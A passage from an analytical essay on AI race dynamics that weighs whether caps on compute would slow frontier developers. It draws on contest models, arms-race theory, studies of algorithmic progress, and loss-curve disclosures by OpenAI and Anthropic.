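The other inputs are illustrative too. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and other values are Gan's own assumptions. The model therefore supports the general result that a modest prize can have a large effect when each developer also ignores most of the danger, but not the specific claim that the prize causes 65% of the race.

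Complete openness would remove both causes. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear all the danger that its work added. In Gan's model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without limits on their compute. Plan A's requirement to publish AI research follows a similar logic. But in practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and the published findings also reach foreign rivals.

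### What the model implies for limits on compute

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. The model can therefore test limits on the share of compute used for research, but it is little help in judging limits on how many chips a developer may own. It has no chip market and no investors, so it leaves out moves such as signing a thirty-year lease to keep a data centre away from a competitor.

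Growth in compute weakens a limit on the share of compute used for research. Halving that share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22.1 months. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed. Compute also keeps growing during the delay, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

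Capping the stock of compute could slow developers more. If compute stayed at its starting level and the research share stayed at 50%, developers would take about 32 months by Gan's equation for progress. Halting the growth of compute would delay them more than three times as long as halving the research share would. This calculation covers only speed, and Gan doesn't work out how a fixed stock of chips would change how hard developers try to race.

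The 69 months require a research share of 0.06%, which is close to a halt, and companies are unlikely to accept such a cap. If the common rule could delay the developers by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7%. The developers would then take 30 months, and the risk of catastrophe would still be 47%.

Developers would have more reason to speed up under the common rule than in the race. In the race, the research share is 50% and no developer gains by going faster, so race activity is high but no race pressure remains. Under the rule, the share is 0.06% and there is little race activity, but each developer could greatly improve its odds by quietly doing more research. The rule controls the effects of the prize and the externality without removing either, so it has to bind every developer and someone has to enforce it.

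### One developer's restraint and the White House Accord

Gan also tests what happens when only one developer adopts the slow pace. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If it cuts its share to 10%, its rivals reduce theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three cut to 10%.

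Rivals could even speed up when one developer holds back slightly. In Gan's model, their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a company keeps if it loses. When the prize is relatively small, slight restraint by one developer encourages its rivals to do more research. Anthropic's six-week training delay, for example, could draw either response.

President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "morally binding", according to Basu. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose what share of its resources goes to research and gains as much as before from arriving early. If the four layers of controls became law, companies would have to follow them but could still set their own pace.

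The accord could make the race safer if its audits led companies to do more safety work. If every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but developers would respond to the lower danger by going faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety work under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

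In that example, developers use 75% of their compute for research and 25% for safety, which leaves none for customers. They can do this in the model because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their goals. A real company that stopped serving customers would lose the income it needs to buy chips, so the model probably exaggerates how far developers would go. The model also doesn't measure how well the accord's auditors would do their work.

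### More rivals and fewer resources

Adding developers makes the race worse in most of these models. In Gan's model, two developers spend 11% of their compute on research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three developers, these figures rise to 50% and 75%. With four, developers spend all the compute they don't use for safety on research, and the risk is 81%. Each newcomer gives a developer one more rival to take the prize from, and each developer also takes into account a smaller share of the danger.

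In Gan's model, new companies bring their own chips, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed amount of resources among however many companies there are. Each company splits its share between speed and safety. Putting more into speed gives it a better chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. When there are more companies, more of the total goes to speed and the risk is higher, even though the total is the same.

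Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that this could explain why some executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a company may want a rule for everyone if it would fall behind by being careful alone.

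Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is below or above the same critical number. When there are few companies, they use some of the extra resources for safety and the risk falls, while with many companies it rises. A cap on compute would therefore delay AGI in either case, but with few companies it could also make AGI more dangerous. Nobody has measured the critical number for the present industry, so it isn't clear which case applies to the handful of developers at the frontier.

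A research-compute cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose would largely avoid this problem, because it restricts speed and leaves developers free to spend more on safety. A stock cap would not avoid it at all, and could also make the race more crowded if it shrank the largest developers until several smaller ones could compete with them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about companies that slow down first. In their model, competitors respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too, and everyone can end up better off. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, because a company that has only promised to spend more on safety can change its mind when a rival releases a better model.

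### When shared danger holds rivals back

Danger can also restrain a race, because a company that causes a catastrophe loses its own future too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when this is enough to make two companies slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety improves at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Danger arises only when the more advanced company is beyond what safety researchers can handle. Both companies then risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

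A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's AI improves. Each company can race at full speed, or it can pace, meaning it improves its AI only as fast as safety improves. Either pattern lasts only if it is an equilibrium, meaning neither company can do better by changing its own behaviour. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number for how dangerous it would be to race when safety has just kept up.

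| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit depends on α − β, the gain when both companies advance together. If the danger is below this limit, both companies would rather race and would break a promise to pace. The upper limit depends on α, a company's gain from its own progress regardless of what the other does. If the danger is above this limit, a company would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival is racing.

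With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its advantage for a short period of safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's example it ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced. So a leader that expects its rival to race will race too. The prize and the danger are the same either way, and whether the companies race or pace depends on what each expects the other to do.

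Danger does not have this effect in every model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter racing. In its model, a developer faces the same risk whether it or its rival deploys AI first, so the risk doesn't affect when it chooses to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can prevent the danger by holding back together, so each has a reason to care how large it is. The effect of danger in these models depends on whether a developer thinks its own restraint could change what happens.

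Fudenberg and Koh's model has no cap, and development costs its companies nothing, so a spending cap would be meaningless there. A cap on compute could be represented as a lower top speed. In the simplest version, where the hazard is the same at any distance beyond safety, lowering the top speed from 1 to 0.75 would halve both limits in the example, to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 would then rule out racing altogether. A cap that holds could therefore make restraint easier to sustain, because a company that started racing would gain less. The calculation assumes that safety research continues at the same speed and that nobody secretly exceeds the cap.

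### When rivals can't see each other

Companies usually know what their rivals have released, but they know much less about what those rivals are testing internally. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by letting each company hide its progress for a fixed time L before it deploys a new system. A company can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the end of that time it leads by L × (1 − g), and the rival can't close the gap by starting to race.

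When the shared danger is moderate, the companies can keep to a slower pace only if each finds out quickly enough what the other is doing. Pacing fails when the danger is low and can last when it is high, however long the delay in finding out. Racing also remains possible at every delay, so openness doesn't guarantee cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company, as Amodei wants, could shorten the delay. A lower top speed would also help, because a company couldn't get as far ahead before its rival noticed.

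At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines companies in this position, where each would stop if its rival did but suspects that the rival may be the kind that never stops. The paper also studies a harsher case, in which a company that stops can't start again.

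When trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. At an intermediate level of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help at the intermediate level. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still. A common starting date for a cap could avoid this waiting, because no company would have to go first.

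In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks than teams that know nothing. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%. But the teams choose only once, so they can't respond to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can use information about its rival to slow down when the rival does, or to punish it for speeding up. The frontier companies release new AI models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's models seem closer to their situation.

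### Fear of a decisive lead

Most of these companies fear losing money, while a state may fear losing its independence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened and take similar steps. Some writers believe that the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world. AI might also help a state make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless, either by finding the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through.

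Other scholars doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them, and some expect spies to erase any lead. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The formal models barely account for this kind of fear. The losers in Gan's contest keep the rest of their value, and a company that falls behind in Fudenberg and Koh's models only earns less. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, which excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. A government that believes a rival's lead would be permanent may be close to having that preference. It would accept more danger than the companies in these models, and money from a windfall clause would hardly reassure it.

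Fear of a rival can also spread to the rival. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States is racing partly against a competitor that hasn't decided to race, and may persuade it to start.

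Supporters of racing often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. A government that takes this response into account may find that holding back serves its own interests, even if it has no concern for the rest of the world.

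Whether China and the United States would accept a common cap depends on which of these causes is strongest. A government that races mainly out of fear should welcome a limit that also holds its rival back, while one that wants to dominate would sign only if it expected to cheat or stay ahead under the limit. The two can look the same from outside because both buy chips as fast as they can.

A cap on chips would at least give frightened governments something to check. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are unreliable, so rivals can easily disagree about who is ahead. Even with a cap, though, a government that feared a decisive lead would still worry about what its rival could build with its permitted chips, because a side with better methods could build more capable AI with the same number of chips.

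## Whether a cap makes rivals compete less hard

Even a cap that both sides obey can leave each eager to break it. The second premise of the case for caps is that a common limit reduces what each party gains by speeding up. Economists have studied whether it does with models of contests, in which rivals spend money to win a prize and the losers don't get their money back. Lobbying, election campaigns and research all work roughly like this.

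### Two equal rivals

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A developer that spends x while its rival spends y can expect

100 × x/(x + y) − x.

If a developer spends x and its rival spends y, one more unit of spending raises the developer's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)². Each developer keeps spending until the next unit would raise its expected winnings by only 1, the unit's cost, which happens when both spend 25. Each then wins half the time and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25.

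If spending is capped at 10, each developer spends 10, saving 15, and still wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 40. Supporters of caps have this situation in mind when they call much of the buying defensive.

But the next unit of spending is now worth 100 × 10/20² = 2.5, against 1 before the cap. If one developer could cheat unnoticed while the other stayed at 10, it would do best to spend about 21.6. It would then win 68% of the time and expect 46.8 instead of 40, while its rival's expected gain would drop from 40 to 21.6. A tighter cap saves the developers more and also gives them more reason to cheat:

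| Cap | What each developer expects | Value of the next unit | Most that a secret breach could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each spends 25) | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 15.3 |

In this example, race activity falls but race pressure rises, as it does under the common rule in Gan's model of competing developers. The second premise, taken strictly, is false here. The developers would still be right to want the cap, because each is better off at 10 than at 25, but only if something stops them from breaking it.

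### When one rival wants the prize more

A cap can even increase activity when rivals are unequal. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) studies two lobbyists competing for a political prize such as a government contract. Unlike in the previous example, whoever spends more is certain to win, however small the difference. Both lobbyists lose what they spent. Economists call this an all-pay auction, and Che and Gale think it also describes research contests.

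Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger party and 50 to the weaker one. The weaker party will never spend more than 50, so the stronger one could make sure of winning by spending 50. But neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would then either spend slightly more or give up and save its money, so both end up choosing at random. The stronger party spends anything from 0 to 50, while the weaker one spends nothing half the time and otherwise anything up to 50. On average, the stronger party spends 25 and the weaker one 12.5, a total of 37.5, and the stronger party wins 75% of the time.

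Under a cap of 24, the stronger party can no longer outspend a rival that spends the full 24. An even chance of winning 50 is worth 25 to the weaker party, so it always spends 24. The stronger party has to spend 24 too, or it would lose for certain. Total spending rises to 48, and each party wins half the time.

A cap between 25 and 50 leaves average total spending at 37.5, one between 18.75 and 25 raises it, and one below 18.75 lowers it. At a cap of 10, for example, the parties spend a total of 20. But the temptation to cheat is very strong at every cap below 25, because a party that secretly spent slightly more than the limit would turn an even chance into a certain win, a gain worth nearly 50 to the stronger party and nearly 25 to the weaker one.

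The stronger party is also worse off. It expects 50 without a cap, 26 under a cap of 24 and 40 under a cap of 10. In this model it would have reason to oppose every cap low enough to change the outcome.

A low cap can also bring in new competitors. Suppose a third party values the prize at 45. It would stay out of the uncapped contest, but under a cap of 14 it joins, because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 15 to it and it would spend only 14. The three parties then spend 42 in total, whereas two parties under the same cap would spend 28. Che and Gale warn that limits on research spending could raise the total in this way and bring an innovation sooner, which is the opposite of what supporters of pacing want.

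The evidence from American politics is weak. Spending on congressional races doubled after the United States limited campaign contributions in the 1970s, which is consistent with Che and Gale's model. But Che and Gale point out that other things changed in those years and that donors found ways around the limits.

### How far the paradox reaches

Che and Gale's result depends heavily on the rule that the higher spender always wins. *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2023) studies contests in which the higher spender may still lose, and finds that total spending is highest when there is no cap. Suppose, as in the equal example, that each party's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, but that the prize is worth 100 to one party and 50 to the other. Without a cap, they spend 22.2 and 11.1. Under a cap of 15, the stronger party cuts its spending to 15 and the weaker one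 raises its own to 12.4. The total falls from 33.3 to 27.4 because the weaker party's increase is smaller than the stronger party's cut.

AI development seems closer to this version. Research depends on ideas and luck, so a developer with 1% more chips can't be sure of getting anywhere first. A cap could still make a smaller developer try harder, but it would probably not raise the total.

*The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that, even in an all-pay auction, a lower cap always reduces the total spending a regulator should expect when they don't know how much each party wants the prize. Lowering the cap may still raise spending between some pairs of rivals.

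The effect of a cap also depends on the number of rivals. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, find that a cap always reduces total spending when there are many contestants and each extra unit costs no more than the last. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect. With two unequal parties, however, a slightly lower cap can make the weaker one switch from often spending nothing to always spending the maximum. The AI frontier has only a handful of companies and two leading states, so the large-contest result gives less assurance that a cap would reduce spending there.

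The effect of a cap also depends on whether each extra unit costs more than the last, as each new data centre does when chipmakers have sold out and the good sites have gone. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, study contestants who don't know each other's strength. They find that a cap never raises the average bid if each extra unit costs the same or less, but can raise it if each costs more and there are enough contestants. A likely reason is that the cap removes the leaders' most expensive units, while those behind them add units that are still cheap. *Bid caps in large contests* (2019) finds that a cap in large contests of this kind always lowers total costs, even when it raises total bids. AI developers could therefore spend less money under a cap on compute and still use more compute between them.

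These models assume that people calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave similarly, a cap that keeps the trailing company close to the leader could make it less reckless, even though Che and Gale would expect it to compete harder. An experimental game is only a rough guide to how company boards would decide.

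### Caps that rivals can exceed at a price

Many real caps are flexible, meaning that anyone willing to pay can exceed them. Israel fined the party of Ehud Barak, who won its 1999 election, $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance law. American baseball charges teams a luxury tax on salaries above its cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in their comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, adapt Che and Gale's model to flexible caps and find that they always reduce bids.

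Suppose the parties can exceed the cap of 24, but each unit above it costs twice as much. The two parties, which value winning at 100 and 50, then together spend an average of 32.4 on the contest itself and 5.1 on penalties. The total of 37.5 is the same as without a cap, and the stronger party still wins 75% of the time. Because it can still outspend its rival, the weaker party's chance of winning doesn't improve. A strict cap of 24, by contrast, raised spending on the contest to 48.

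In their reply, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (2006) accept that a fine doesn't change the total cost, but show that other penalties can raise it when one party can compete at lower cost than the other. The threat of prison, for example, adds the same burden for both, which shrinks the stronger party's relative advantage and makes the contest closer. A limit on money can have the same effect if the stronger party is better at raising funds, because that party then has to rely more on what it does less well.

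A charge on compute above a limit might therefore slow AI developers with less risk of backfiring than an absolute ceiling. But developers would pay as much in total as before, so they would have little reason to ask for the charge. And a government that feared for its survival might pay almost any charge.

### When holdings last

Each contest so far starts from nothing, but chips last for years and a discovery lasts indefinitely. Models of arms races deal with such stocks. The best known is by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who worked on it between the world wars. In his model, each side's stock of arms changes every year by

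k × (rival's stock) − a × (own stock) + g.

Here k measures how strongly a side reacts to its rival's arms, a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g covers motives that don't depend on the rival's arms, such as ambition or an old grievance. If k = 0.6, a = 1 and g = 10 for both sides, each side's stock of arms settles at 25.

Suppose a treaty then caps both stocks at 10. Each side would like to add 6 in the first year, whereas at 25 neither wanted to add anything, so the pressure has risen, as in the contest between equals. But the stock that each side would be content with has fallen from 25 to 16, because its rival's stock is now smaller. The cap has reduced the part of the race that comes from fear but has not changed g.

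If g is zero and k equals a, each side wants exactly as much as its rival has. If both hold 10, neither wants more, so neither has a reason to break the cap. A stock cap could therefore ease competition between developers or states that only want to keep level, provided each can see what the other holds. It would have much less effect on a company that wants to win the market.

Disarmament can make war more likely, as the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito showed in 1984. The sides in Richardson's model react mechanically, but Intriligator and Brito modelled governments that think about how a missile war would go. Large arsenals on both sides deter a first strike because enough missiles would survive to retaliate, so if both sides cut down to small arsenals, each may be tempted to shoot first.

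How much a breach matters also depends on how the value of a stock grows with its size. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, observe that one more ship changes the balance of power less when each side has a hundred than when each has one. Deep cuts therefore make every hidden ship more valuable. But developing a new technology can work the other way. A country that has almost built its first nuclear weapon has gained very little, because most of the gain comes with the last breakthrough. Stafford and Trager think the race for powerful AI is more like the nuclear case.

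If they are right, a cap could reduce the pressure to race when it is far below the compute needed for a decisive AI system. Suppose such a system needs 1,000 units. A developer capped at 100 would gain little by secretly using 50 more, but one capped at 950 could win the race that way. Nobody knows where the threshold is, which is also why Scher and colleagues set their limits on training runs so low.

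Lasting stocks also make it harder for rivals to enforce a cap themselves. Suppose the two equal developers repeat their contest, starting from nothing each time. A developer that breaks the cap of 10 gains 6.8 once. If its rival then abandons the cap, both go back to spending 25, and the cheater loses 15 in every later round. Cheating would leave it worse off overall if it valued even one later round at more than 45% of the present one. But if the breach gives it a permanent lead, the threat of its rival returning to the race deters it much less.

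Stafford and Trager describe a similar problem with deals in which a leader pays a laggard not to race. Once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Likewise, a cap without an outside enforcer holds only while each side can still catch up.

### What happens to safety research

Safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else, so a stock cap leaves fewer for them too. If the developer with a million H100-equivalents had to give up half and cut every activity equally, its safety researchers would have 25,000 instead of 50,000. They might have trouble keeping even those. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded supply. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week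 of 2026.

Fewer chips for safety would matter less if models also became less dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model identical developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ), where performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β.

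The exponent α measures how much extra compute improves safety, β measures how much it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute improves safety only if θβ is greater than α. They checked this by solving their mathematical model for many sets of values, but did not prove it in general.

Their model has no cap, but halving every developer's compute would work in the same direction. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ = 2, halving both kinds of compute raises that chance to about 93%, because the weaker model is much easier to control. If θ = 0.5, the chance falls to about 88%. Developers would also change how they divide their compute, which would soften the effect without reversing it. Little evidence exists about which case is closer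 to the truth. Jensen and colleagues also find that when θ is high, a narrower gap between developers can lead both to neglect safety, much as Armstrong and colleagues found.

Gan's assumptions are more favourable to a cap. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated chips, because they can study models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of their share of compute. If a cap halved total compute and left the shares unchanged, safety researchers would learn as fast as before, while capability research would slow to 71% of its old speed. If that half depended on the number of chips they had rather than their share, safety research would slow to 85% of its old speed. Either way, safety researchers would have learned more by the time the next, more capable model arrived than they would have without a cap.

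That benefit would disappear if developers took too many chips from safety research. If compute for capability research were halved, safety research could lose about 83% of its chips before researchers learned less between capability levels than they would without a cap. But a developer that met the cap by serving fewer customers could keep capability research at full speed, and then any cut to safety research would only reduce what researchers learned. A stock cap wouldn't prevent this, which is a reason to combine it with a minimum for safety research.

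The timing of such a minimum matters because, in Gan's model, safety research does the most good early, when its lessons can protect people from all the later dangers. Of the plans Gan tested that don't cut capability research, the best starts with more than a third of all compute on safety, then lowers that share to 5% by halfway to the final level of capability. A sudden cap could reduce safety research just when it is most useful.

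Gan finds that cutting capability research adds at most one percentage point of protection, but that figure also assumes such research uses 50% of the compute. If it uses 65%, cutting it as well could lower the risk of catastrophe by a further 8.5 points, provided customers couldn't use the compute this freed at the end. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. A company like that should probably take extra chips for safety from capability research, which a research-compute cap would restrict directly.

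### When the premise holds

A cap is likely to reduce race activity if luck plays a large part in who wins, or if the rivals are about equally strong. If the rivals are unequal and the slightest lead decides the winner, a cap reduces race activity only if it is low enough that two parties spending up to the limit together spend less than before, and only if it doesn't attract too many newcomers.

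A cap can reduce race pressure under narrower conditions. It can do so if rivals mainly want to keep level and can see each other's holdings, or if the compute that anyone could add would still leave them far from a decisive result. Shared danger may also reduce the pressure, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the maximum speed is lower.

Otherwise, penalties have to be large enough to deter breaches. Under the cap of 10, a secret breach was worth 6.8. If inspectors caught one breach in four, the penalty would have to be over 27, more than either developer would have spent on the whole race without a cap.

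## Whether competition moves to inputs the cap leaves free

In the contests described so far, rivals can only spend more or less on one thing. AI developers facing a cap on compute may instead put more effort into training methods, data or researchers, much as navies built more cruisers after a treaty limited their battleships. How much this undermines the cap depends on how large an advantage compute gives and how well other inputs can replace it.

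Researchers often describe the strength of a training run as a product:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency of the methods.

A cap limits the FLOP in a training run, but algorithmic progress keeps raising what developers can do with each FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate threefold, and Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At threefold a year, a run capped at 10^26 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^27 after 25 months. At sixfold, it would take about 15. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap by at least two-thirds every year.

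Much of the gain in training efficiency comes from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public data of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, which is slightly less than doubling each year.

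That is well below the other estimates, perhaps because Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 FLOP. Many methods help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A low cap on training runs would therefore also make some methods less useful, so progress would erode the cap more slowly than the yearly figures suggest.

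### How lasting an advantage compute gives

By some measures, a developer that outspends its rivals gets only a temporary lead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and methods. Under the paper's scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much effective compute.

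Suppose both developers start with models that fail at 10% of some set of tasks. Methods improve threefold a year, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, and only the bigger spender raises its budget, 2.5-fold a year. After four years the cheaper model fails at 4.3% of the tasks and the other at 2.5%. After ten years the rates are 1.2% and 0.3%. The gap has shrunk from 1.9 percentage points to 0.9, but the cheaper model now fails four times as often as the other, up from 1.8 times.

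After ten years, a customer who only wants most answers to be right would hardly notice the difference, but a government planning a long cyber operation, which one mistake could ruin, would care about the ratio. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, developers' scores eventually converge. On measures without one, such as the length of task a model can finish, the gap may last or grow. The premise that compute gives an advantage is therefore stronger for military rivals, and for markets where the best product takes most of the sales, than for everyday services.

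### What it takes to invent a method

A cap could slow algorithmic progress if inventing new methods takes a lot of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on past inventions. Barnett works at MIRI, the institute whose draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. He started with Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose makers had described their training in detail. In these and three predecessors, he found 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

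For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used for every model the researchers had trained for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of their hardware. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. The developer with a million H100-equivalents could do that much computation in 0.04 seconds.

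Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop. These include faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model, though checking them may require many chips at once. For ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, the researchers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s, but only briefly.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, which is half the size of the clusters MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

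Losing half the innovations could still slow progress a good deal. If all of them contributed equally, a threefold yearly improvement would fall to 1.7-fold, and it would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1 before a capped run could match one ten times its size. But Barnett didn't measure how much each innovation contributes, so the loss could be much larger or smaller.

The catalogue also understates how much compute research uses. It covers published successes, so it leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work behind each paper and much of the later testing in large models. It excludes the private methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all work after pretraining. But it records what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Researchers with fewer chips can run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner, as Chinese developers have had reason to do under export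 controls.

Research is also using more compute. Excluding innovations that took almost none, the FLOP used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might slow progress, although they would be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

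A research-compute cap of 15% would be far looser. It would leave the million-chip developer 150,000 chips for capability research, 150 times what the median project of 2028 would need. At full speed, those chips could complete 13 such projects a day, compared with 39 on the 450,000 chips the developer used before the cap. Its researchers could still test any single idea, but only a third as many in total. Barnett's method can't show how much progress they would lose, because he checks whether each successful innovation fits under a cap and leaves out the failures that came before it.

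### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so more compute alone is unlikely to explain the change.

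The data have weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is possible but unlikely. Broader measures of capability show much less acceleration than the loss does.

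Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's loss curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the details in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan wrote that recent growth in capability has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training all need it.

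A cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 is ten times higher than that, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 is a hundred times lower. But methods that improved threefold a year would make up that factor of 100 in about four years, or in about two and a half if they improved sixfold a year.

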